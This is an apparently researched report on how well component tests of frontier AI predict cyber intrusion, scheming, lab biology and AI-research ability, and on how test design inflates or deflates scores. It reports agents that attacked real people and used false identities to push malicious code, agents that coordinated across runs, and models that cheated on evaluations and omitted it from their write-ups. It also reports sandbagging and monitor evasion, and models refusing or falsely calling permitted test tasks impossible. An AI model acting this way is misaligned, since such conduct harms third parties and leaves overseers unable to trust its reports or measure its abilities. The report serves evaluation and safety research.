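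In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. *Information Age* reported in November 2026 that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, and that the prime minister called its direct effects minor. A cyber range can record whether an agent triggers an alert, but not how long the people responsible for a real system would take to learn of a breach.

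A successful breach is strong evidence that the agent had the abilities it required. Breaches are much less useful for estimating how often an agent would succeed, because the public hears about them but not about failed attempts. AISI's own incident is more informative about the success rate because the number of runs is known.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in July 2026 that compared two cyber ranges across seven models. According to OpenAI, the agents had to compromise three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. AISI gave them internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

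In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It created false identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases because the outcome depended on people being alert.

Nobody had asked the agents to deceive anyone. They were trying to solve the range, and in some runs a faulty prompt had led them to believe that this was impossible within its limits. Some behaved the same way even when they had the instructions they needed. The agents had found a route through people and shared software that was not part of the test's design. They could not have tried it in a closed range, so such a test could have understated the number of routes open to an agent. A closed range would also have had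 no human reviewer to stop them, so it could have overstated how easily an agent would succeed.

The incident also gives reason to doubt that runs are independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them. If attempts can build on each other, ten attempts may achieve more than the success rates of ten separate attempts would suggest.

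Anthropic has identified four more incidents, all in tests that the same outside partner built. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. These incidents are harder to interpret as evidence of what a model would choose to do, because Claude had reason to think nothing around it was real. Anthropic nevertheless now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures about cyber tests.

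AISI has since developed a safe way to measure the behaviour seen in its own incident. In September 2026, it reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through shared software more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

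## Have early-warning tests predicted scheming, laboratory and research ability?

Component tests gave perhaps a year's warning of complete network intrusions and of simple forms of self-replication. They have a poorer record for scheming (covertly pursuing goals that conflict with the developer's), laboratory biology and AI research, partly because the whole activity is harder to define and test in these fields.

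### Precursors of scheming

Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compares early-warning tests for scheming with later tests of scheming itself. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, built the early-warning tests in May 2024 to measure two precursor capabilities, and based its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-4o on them. It published the scheming tests in December 2024. For the comparison, it ran each of 22 models 100 times on every test in both sets.

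One precursor was self-reasoning, the ability to reason about one's own situation. In one task, the model has to write an email containing a particular word, but a filter scrambles that word whenever the model writes it. The model must notice this and remove the word from the filter's list. The other precursor was theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what someone else knows. In one task, the model uses a doctor's email to order supplies for a gender-reveal party and must keep the parent from learning the baby's sex early.

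In the scheming tests, the model receives a goal and then discovers that its developers or users want something else. The tests record whether the model deceives or undermines them to pursue the goal.

Every test had easy, medium and hard versions, which differed in how much help the model got. In the easy version of the filter task, the model got an explanation of the filter and the location of the list. In the medium version, it got a suggestion to try out the word and look for clues, and in the hard version it got no hint.

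Apollo first checked whether these difficulty levels worked as intended. Scores on the precursor tests fell in 75.9% of cases from easy to medium and rose in 8.3%. Scores on the scheming tests fell in 55.3% of cases and rose in 7.9% between the same levels. Many more scores stayed the same from medium to hard because many models scored zero on both.

Apollo also found that a general measure of model ability correlated strongly with the precursor scores (r = 0.816) and less strongly with the scheming scores (r = 0.412). Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation that general ability accounts for, about 67% for the precursor scores and 17% for the scheming scores. The scheming correlation fell just short of statistical significance, which with 22 models requires a correlation of about 0.42. Because the precursor scores followed general ability so closely, evaluators may have learned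 little from them that an ordinary benchmark would not have shown.

An evaluator who uses a precursor as an alarm has to choose two thresholds, the precursor score that sets off the alarm and the scheming score that counts as dangerous. Apollo tried ten values of each, or 100 pairs at every difficulty level, and counted the errors for each pair. If the alarm is set at 0.3 and the danger level at 0.1, a model that scores 0.2 on the precursors and 0.4 on scheming is a miss, because it counts as dangerous but did not set off the alarm. A model that scores 0.5 on the precursors and 0.05 on scheming is a false alarm.

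Some pairs of alarm and danger thresholds had few misses, but often only because hardly any model reached the danger threshold, as when it was set at 0.85. Apollo found misses at many pairs where the alarm threshold was at or above the danger threshold. If models always scored higher on the precursors than on scheming, there would be no misses when the two thresholds were equal, since any model above 0.3 on scheming, for example, would also be above 0.3 on the precursors. Apollo considered the error rates far too high for high-stakes decisions.

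It also tested how well a straight-line formula could predict scheming scores from precursor scores. R-squared, the share of the variation in scheming scores that the formula accounts for, was low. The easy precursors predicted the easy scheming tests better than the harder precursors predicted the harder scheming tests. Even this result benefits from hindsight, because nobody in May 2024 could have known which later tests would be most predictable.

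The hard precursor tasks were uninformative or even misleading. Models should score higher on a precursor than on the capability it warns about, and they mostly did on the easy and medium versions, but not on the hard ones. Apollo thinks this is because the hard tasks often depended on a single unusual insight. In the filter task, for example, a model without a hint has to suspect that something is altering its output. Outputs are rarely altered in normal use, so even very capable models often didn't check, and scored zero. An evaluator who chose the hard version to be strict would therefore have been less likely to get a warning.

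Apollo published this study as a research note, with less rigour than a full paper, and thought both sets of tests could be much better. The scheming tests measure propensity as well as capability. A model that is able to scheme but not inclined to would score low on them, and no precursor test of ability alone could predict that. The weak relationship may therefore be partly due to the scheming tests, but the study cannot show how much.

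Apollo recommends more research into how well tests predict one another. It also advises evaluators to try to test the capability of interest directly before building a precursor test. Direct testing is practical for scheming, because a model can deceive a fictional employer in an isolated environment without harming anyone. In biology, a direct test could require making a dangerous virus.

### Biology on a computer and in a laboratory

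By 2025, models were doing very well on biology tests taken on a computer. The AI Security Institute found that every frontier model it tested was better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. The experts scored 44%, and the best models scored a little over 80%.

Models had also become good at finding the DNA sequences needed to design plasmids, the small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes. In the easier version of the test, the institute told the model which database entries to retrieve. In the harder version, the model had to work out which sequences it needed and where to find them. Models could do both by late 2025, but they still struggled to join the sequences into a complete design.

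A model's high scores on computer-based tests do not show that a beginner could use it to succeed in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether beginners could do so in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial run by Active Site, a nonprofit in Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. A randomly chosen group of 77 could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet.

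The participants' tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA into plasmids and producing a virus widely used as a research tool. The researchers assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This surprised most of the people Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked to predict the result for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

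| | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Result of the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' estimates were the furthest off. They overestimated even the beginners who worked without models, so part of their error was about the beginners' ability rather than the effect of AI.

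The model group did better on the individual parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the model group than of the other group completed the step. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. Still, they suggest that models helped people to get started and to get further, even though few finished.

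The trial was too small to show whether models helped with the three tasks as a whole. Its result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the lower rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

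The effect was much larger for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners biology problems that took up to 13 hours. Beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert score. The models working alone often did better than the beginners who used them, so people were not getting the models' best performance even on tasks that required no lab equipment.

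### Was hands-on skill the missing part?

One explanation for the trial's result is that beginners lack tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing laboratory work rather than reading about it. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits this explanation because a video can show a technique that is hard to put into words.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that much of the failure happened before participants assembled any DNA, when they had to choose the right pieces from a list. This step needed no laboratory skill. By the trial's original count, 56 people in the model group chose correctly, but only 12 went on to produce the correct plasmids. That count had suggested that about four out of five failed at the hands-on part.

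But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones. The researchers checked the participants' notebooks to see what they had used in their last attempt. Only 29 had used the right pieces and a suitable method, so the success rate in the hands-on part could have been as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%. Many of the others had followed wrong advice from a model.

If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have produced the plasmids instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But it shows how one badly measured step can distort the explanation for a failure. The original scoring counted the choice of materials as passed even though people had often chosen wrongly, which made the next step look harder than it was.

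Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions, and they expect that a new trial could find a larger benefit. The forecasters expected less from better models. After they learned the 2025 result, their median prediction for the model group was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. The reanalysis seems a better guide than these forecasts because it identifies specific errors that newer models no longer make.

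*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) also argues that inexperience is weak protection, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial offers some support for this. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher. However, very few people in either group completed all three tasks. Although the trial tested individual tasks under realistic conditions, it left out much of what a real project would require. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to carry the product of one task into the next.

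The trial's result also applies only to the models of mid-2025. Companies could once cite benchmarks on which models did worse than experts as evidence of low risk. In a February essay published by METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers points out that models now beat experts on most of those benchmarks, so companies can no longer use them this way. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, and that recent gains have come mainly on difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real risks.

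Trials cannot easily replace the benchmarks. This one cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The METR essay proposes a trial about every six months to check what the benchmark scores mean in practice. It also warns that trials may underestimate the danger, because participants can be slow to learn how to use a model well and others may later build tools that make the model more useful.

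### AI research: working code and weak papers

In AI research, as in biology, models do best on the parts of the work that are easy to score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, the best models have a 50% time horizon of up to 27 hours.

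A researcher also has to decide what to try, what evidence would answer the question and when to give up on an idea. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested these abilities with "shadow evaluations", in which an agent received the central question of a paper that was not yet public and wrote its own paper on it. The researchers who wrote the original paper, having spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

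The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, separate computing credits, and internet access. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, which received scores of 2 and 1 on a six-point scale.

The agents understood the questions and proposed ideas close to the authors' own. They tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the negative results as real findings. Both gave up on their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent and hours remaining.

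The agents also had good reason to know their papers were poor. They sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and none of the reviews recommended acceptance. The reviews raised many of the problems the human authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures, so a single weak model or scaffold is unlikely to fully explain them.

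AI-written papers have passed peer review, including one at a conference workshop and one at a main conference in 2025. This is weaker evidence of research ability than it seems. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by the research group Epoch AI that gives a numerical result rather than a yes-or-no one. Each agent had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to invent a new method for the later stages of training a model. Epoch compared the result with a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen.

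After Epoch adjusted for training speed, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. The unadjusted figure was 35%, but the model's method made training much slower. The improvement also seemed to come from existing methods that the model had access to. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Both acknowledged in their records that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. An evaluator who relied on the write-ups would have recorded two successes.

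The Epoch test also casts some doubt on the idea that agents have mastered engineering and lack only judgement. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human method in their training data, and Astra used part of it, but neither matched the original result. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the paper. Kirgis and colleagues counted the engineering as done if the experiments ran, which is a lower standard than matching the inventors' results.

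Ordinary programming shows a similar gap between code that works and code that is good enough to use. In August 2025, METR reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code for 18 real tasks in open-source projects passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. Human reviewers found that none of the passing code was ready to use, because of problems such as missing tests and poor code quality. In 2026, METR asked maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review AI-written changes that had passed a standard coding benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected about half. These agents are now old, but the difference between automatic scoring and human review affects any component test that relies on automatic scoring.

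The companies themselves have reported evidence on the other side. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out later-stage training of a smaller model, Luna, saving OpenAI's researchers several weeks. The Decoder reported that Sol's instructions were fairly vague. It also reported Anthropic's statement that people now make less than 10% of the decisions about the direction of work done with Claude.

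These claims are compatible with the outside tests. Training a small model by a known method is a large and valuable task, but it does not require the agent to discover anything. If people make only a few of the decisions, those may include the ones the agents in the shadow evaluations got wrong. OpenAI itself judged that Sol did not reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in its safety framework. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page document containing that judgement does not mention the work on Luna, so outsiders have little evidence to judge by.

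METR (2026) warned in July that benchmarks of AI research often do not reflect work at the frontier. Agents may solve textbook problems well and still be unable to improve algorithms that experts have already optimised heavily. Few of these benchmarks include a human score for comparison, and those that do usually stop at 8 or 40 hours of work.

Models score lower on more realistic work than on most benchmarks, but their scores are no longer close to zero. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models scored 65% on average on tasks that Epoch's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. A senior researcher at Epoch had earlier tried AI on a smaller set of tasks, and it failed every one.

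### What people and laboratories supply

The agents in all three fields did better when the evaluators had already defined the problem. A model could remove a word from a filter's list when given a hint, but without the hint it often did not notice the filter. Agents ran the experiments for a research paper but did not recognise that the results were too weak to publish. In the biology trial, the human participants had to notice that the model's advice was wrong, and many did not. Component tests, in which the evaluators choose the task, rarely measure this ability to notice a problem.

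Apollo's hard precursors could miss a model that was able to scheme, but in biology and AI research, high component scores would have led evaluators to expect more success on the larger task than they found. Whether those scores were false alarms or early warnings depends on how soon models can do the rest of the task. That lag has been measured for cyber intrusion, but not for biology or AI research.

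The fields also differ in whether people do part of the work. A scheming model needs no helper, so a test in an isolated environment can cover most of what it would do. In AI research, people usually choose the question and supply the computing power, so an agent that fails alone could still speed up research a great deal if a person stopped it from pursuing bad ideas. A test of end-to-end ability would not detect that speedup.

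In biology, someone has to provide a laboratory and materials and do the physical work. A model's score on a computer-based test does not measure whether its user can meet these needs. A beginner who improves with practice or finds an experienced partner may also succeed later with the same model that was no help before.

Automated laboratories could do some of the hands-on work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and operate the equipment. People built the laboratory, prepared and restocked its supplies, and fixed some equipment failures. Its demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, without cells or animals, and did not test whether a beginner could do dangerous work with it. But the person requesting an experiment does not need the skill to carry it out.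 If such laboratories become widely available, a trial in which beginners did everything by hand could understate what the same models would let them do.

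## What makes component scores too high or too low, and can test design correct it?

A component score can misstate a model's ability on the component itself, even before anyone uses it to judge the whole activity. The score is too low if the evaluators fail to draw out an ability the model has. It is too high if the task is easier than the real step, or if the model gets the right result in a way the evaluators did not mean to allow. Both errors can occur in one test, and evaluators cannot tell from the score which is larger.

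### Why a score can be too low

A weak scaffold can make component scores too low. The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks improving the scaffold around a leading model and raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. Its best scaffold solved a quarter of the tasks with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed to do the same. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved models by as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would have.

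Token limits can affect scores even more. When AISI raised the limit on its cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated 80% time horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to 14. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long one. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the most like a complete dangerous activity. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens, so a low limit understates progress. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

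A long run is cheap, averaging about $10 at 50 million tokens according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. At that price, running 71 tasks ten times each would cost about $7,000 per model. But each doubling of the token limit adds only about as many points as the last, so the final few points are expensive.

Extra tokens do not always help. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models a much larger token allowance than usual on five public benchmarks.

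| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

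Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little because their usual limits were already high. Scores on HealthBench hardly changed even though its limit rose more than 600-fold, probably because a model cannot check a medical answer the way it can run a program. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, by contrast, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even those scores understate what the models can do.

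Models sometimes fail a task because they don't try it. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examines the logs of 6,390 runs by nine models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks. One model did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its runs. It mostly repeated that it could not comply, often by submitting this as its answer, and it used the submission tool about 60,000 times in 710 runs.

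Those refusals are hard to correct for because refusals tend to cluster on particular tasks. If they had fallen at random, evaluators could divide the score by 0.7. A model that succeeds in half the attempts it engages with would score 35%, and the correction would restore the 50%. But a model that refuses a task every time scores zero on it, and dividing by 0.7 still gives zero. On seven of ten unsolved tasks that AISI looked at closely, this model hardly used its main tools in the attempt examined.

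Other models gave up partway. On a sample of unsolved tasks, three of them told the user the task was impossible, asked for more information or gave the user instructions in 20% to 60% of their messages. The newest model from each of the two developers rarely did this, although one still triggered its developer's usage-policy warning in 31% of attempts.

A test can also be run too early. A newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview (a version saved during development) did better on the cyber ranges than the first, and AISI then warned that later versions of the same model can change AISI's estimates of what the best models can do. An official finding about one checkpoint would therefore not cover a later version under the same name.

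### Deliberate underperformance

Better scaffolds and larger budgets do not help if a model is sandbagging, or deliberately hiding what it can do. The AI Security Institute confirmed that models can sandbag subtly when told to. It then used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for unprompted sandbagging. It found no model reasoning about an intention to underperform, though a few models noticed they were being tested and acted differently.

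Finding zero cases in 2,700 would normally put the true rate below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. But that limit covers only the cases the monitor would catch. If the monitor caught one in ten, the limit would be about 1%, and if a model underperformed without writing down its reasons, the search would probably miss it. This is a realistic worry because in AISI's later work on cheating, models often broke the rules of a test without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

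Evaluators can also use deception probes, small programs trained to recognise signs of sandbagging in a model's internal activity. These worked well on small models at every level of task difficulty. On a larger model doing a more complex task, both the probe and the monitor were less accurate. Monitors in particular can mistake honest errors for sandbagging, and models make more of them on hard tasks, which matter most for dangerous capabilities.

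### Why a score can be too high

Prepared tasks and missing defences can make a model look more capable than it is, as the cyber results showed. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all of Irregular's single-objective tasks but only 15% of the challenges on real products, and no model finished the AISI range that had basic protections. AISI is now adding active defences to its ranges, which should show how much those defences affect results.

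The effect of supplied access on scores is harder to estimate. The Fudan systems received a login and Palisade's agents had to break in, but these were different models on different tasks. Running one model both with and without the login would measure the effect.

Hints can raise scores. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed a simulated security task in 94.3% of runs when a message told it which kind of connection each service used, and in 64.4% when it got an uninformative message of the same length. The hint didn't include any passwords or any part of the answer.

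Telling the model whether its answer is right also raises its score. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly and counted a run as a success if any answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra submissions added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when it didn't. Whether this feedback is realistic depends on the activity. An intruder learns at once whether a password works, but someone designing an experiment may wait weeks for a result.

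A model may also score too high because it already knows the answer or looks it up. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched CAISI's old test logs for cheating. On Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, the model succeeded by finding a solution online in at least 0.3% of the logs. CAISI traced three of these cases to GPT-5 and one to o3. On an internal test of known software flaws, the model crashed the target server instead of exploiting the flaw in at least 4.8% of the logs, and the automatic scoring counted this as a success. These percentages are small, but they cover only what the log search could find. If a model memorised a solution during training, the log would contain no web search to reveal this.

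Cheating attempts are more common than successful cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat in some cyber tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. Asking the models about cheating was little use because they did not consistently admit to it and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI reads transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published scores.

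How evaluators count cheating can greatly change a score. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold. When METR counted cheating attempts as failures, its usual practice, the 50% time horizon was about 11 hours. When it counted them as successes, the figure was over 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% range of 13 to 11,400 hours. The range was so wide because several of the most informative long tasks had no data left.

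Each of these choices biases the score. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can make the score too low, because the model might have solved the task without cheating, while counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it did not use. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

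### Did the agent reach the step being tested?

If a run stops at step 4, it provides no evidence about step 5. Counting that run as a failure at step 5 makes the score for that step too low. *Beyond End-to-End Success* corrects this by reporting success on a step only among the runs that reached it, along with the share of runs that did. The paper uses "exposure" to mean reaching the point where the agent can first use the ability in question.

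The main example is a task meant to test whether an agent can remember information and use it later. The agent has to find the information on a simulated network, carry out 2, 8 or 20 other actions, and then use what it found. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed the task in 5 of 15 runs and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 15, which made Flash appear to have a poor memory.

But Flash saw the information in only 6 of its 15 runs, and it finished 5 of those 6:

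5/15 = 6/15 × 5/6

The model reached the point where the task tested its memory in 40% of runs, and succeeded in 83% of those. Nine of its ten failures came before that point, so they gave no evidence about its memory. In at least some of those nine, it kept trying to log in to one service without looking at what the others offered.

To test whether this was the obstacle, the researchers set up 92 new copies of the task and ran each with the hint about connections, with the uninformative message, and with no message. The hint raised the share of runs that reached the information from 65.5% to 95.4%. Of all the runs that reached it, 97.6% finished the task, so Flash had little trouble with memory.

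The researchers then repeated the experiment on the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, with the messages and the analysis plan fixed in advance. This time, the same hint lowered the share of runs in which the model reached the information, from 98.9% with the uninformative message to 79.1%. The model also finished only 36.1% of the runs in which it had seen the information. Its main weakness came later in the task, so an evaluator who assumed it would fail at the same step as its predecessor would have tested the wrong step.

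The study does not explain the later failures. Both models worked under the same limits, including 1,024 tokens per response, and these limits may have suited the newer model less well.

A step's score can also be too high if it counts only the runs that reach that step. If an agent reaches step 5 only when the first four steps go smoothly, the remaining steps may also be easier than average in those runs.

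### What ten runs can show

AISI usually runs each task ten times, which leaves a lot of uncertainty about the true success rate. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 26% after ten failures, and anywhere from roughly 11% to 60% after three successes in ten runs. With 30 successes in 100 runs, the range narrows to between 22% and 40%. The range for three successes is the Wilson interval, a common approximation. The exact method, used above for the Fudan trials, is more cautious and gives a wider range.

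If a model succeeds in three of ten runs, that is too few runs to tell with confidence whether its true success rate is below a 50% threshold. The uncertainty is greater for steps that few runs reach. If only two of the ten runs reach step 5 and both fail there, the true success rate at that step could still be 78%.

More runs cannot make up for too few tasks. Mythos Preview had a perfect score on AISI's six longest cyber tasks, but even if those six were a random sample of long tasks, the model might solve as few as 61% of such tasks.

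Evaluators also have to decide in advance when to stop. In METR's example protocol for testing autonomous capabilities, a developer that needs to show its model is below a threshold either reruns all the tasks or treats the model as above the threshold if the 95% interval includes it. Rerunning the tasks until the result is favourable would produce too many false reassurances, so METR requires a statistical correction for stopping early. An institute trying to show that a model is above a threshold would need the same correction.

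### A design that could support an official finding

The errors have different causes, so no single remedy would be enough. A test meant to support a halt finding could combine seven elements.

| Element | Error it reduces | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Published breakdown of the activity | Missing routes; changing which steps count after seeing the scores | Routes that nobody thinks of |
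| Prediction of whole-task success, made beforehand | Explanations fitted to the result | A lucky prediction |
| Held-back end-to-end test | Memorised tasks; difficulty in joining steps | Simplified settings and missing defenders |
| Runs started from intermediate steps | Steps the agent never reached | Starting points tidier than the agent's own work |
| Equal elicitation | Weak scaffolds, small budgets, refusals | Deliberate underperformance |
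| Replication by a second institute | Bugs and overlooked cheating | Assumptions that both institutes share |
| Back-testing on older models | Unknown rates of misses and false alarms | New models that fail in new places |

The institute could publish the breakdown without the tasks. Outsiders need to see that the breakdown lists an identity check as a required step, for example, to point out that someone could rent the server on the model's behalf. They do not need the test itself, and publishing it would let future models train on the answers.

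The prediction should be a number with a range. The institute could calculate it from success rates at each milestone, but Højmark and colleagues found that such estimates were too low when agents could take other routes, so the institute would need to adjust the estimate using results from older models. It should also fix the run order, prompts and method of analysis before the first run, as the Gemini study did. Ten runs are a weak check on a prediction, because if the institute predicts a 30% success rate, anything from one to six successes would be unsurprising.

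METR's protocol separates the tasks evaluators use to improve their scaffold from the held-back tasks that determine the score. An end-to-end test needs the same separation, and it stays useful only while it is secret. Once it has influenced a decision, it may need replacing. METR warns that when tests change after a model crosses a threshold, developers will be under pressure to shape the new tests to get the result they want. An institute independent of the developers should therefore write the new tests.

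Evaluators can already start runs partway through a task. The AI Security Institute tested models separately on each of the first three stages of a nine-stage range and found that they increasingly passed the easiest stage but rarely passed the other two. An ordinary run that stopped at the first stage would have left the other two untested. Where possible, the starting point should come from one of the agent's own successful runs, including its half-finished files and wrong turns. If no run got that far, evaluators have to prepare the starting point themselves, and the score may be too high.

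Equal elicitation should mean equal effort rather than identical prompts, because the same prompt can help one model and harm another, as the Gemini hint did. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range, so that readers can see whether a score is still rising at the limit. METR suggests a computing budget of at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task. To judge whether the effort was sufficient, it suggests asking whether another team could quickly and predictably get a better score.

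A second institute could answer that question by trying. It should build its own scaffold and read the transcripts independently, since rerunning the first institute's code would reproduce its bugs. The UK and US institutes have worked together on an AISI assessment of the open-weight model Kimi K3, but a joint assessment is not an independent check. Neither institute should need the developer's permission to publish. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol required OpenAI's review and approval. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information and advised readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

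Back-testing would show whether earlier models that scored high on the component tests also succeeded at the whole activity, as Apollo's study did for scheming. The institute would have to retest the older models with current scaffolds and budgets, because their original scores came from weaker elicitation. Even then, it would have few useful cases. If only five older models could complete the whole activity and the component tests had flagged all five, the true miss rate could still be as high as 45%.

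This design is probably affordable, since METR intended its own protocol, which shares several elements, to take a small team about a month and cost a few million dollars. The design would work best for cyber intrusion, where institutes already have ranges on which to run the whole task. In biology, where a complete test could be dangerous, the held-back test would have to stop short of the full activity, and the back-test would have no complete successes to compare against. A finding there would depend much more on whether the task had been divided into the right components.

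## What do existing rules and treaty proposals accept as evidence?

There appears to have been no international agreement in force in December 2026 under which a test result could stop frontier training. The treaties that would create such a rule are drafts by private groups, and AI companies' own thresholds are voluntary. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most powerful models, but the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Congress had not passed any of the bills that would let the US government block dangerous models.

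Whoever writes the first halt clause will probably borrow from existing rules and treaty proposals. These accept very different kinds of evidence, from an average score on a list of tasks to a company's expectations about models it has not built yet.

### Anthropic's move from scores to arguments

Under Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, a model's score on component tasks could in principle have led the company to pause training. The policy treated a 50% aggregate success rate on a list of tasks as an early sign that a model could replicate by itself. A model that reached this level needed stronger safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

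Because that score was an average, it did not show whether the failed tasks included a step that every route to replication requires. This limitation mattered less because the policy called the result only an early sign.

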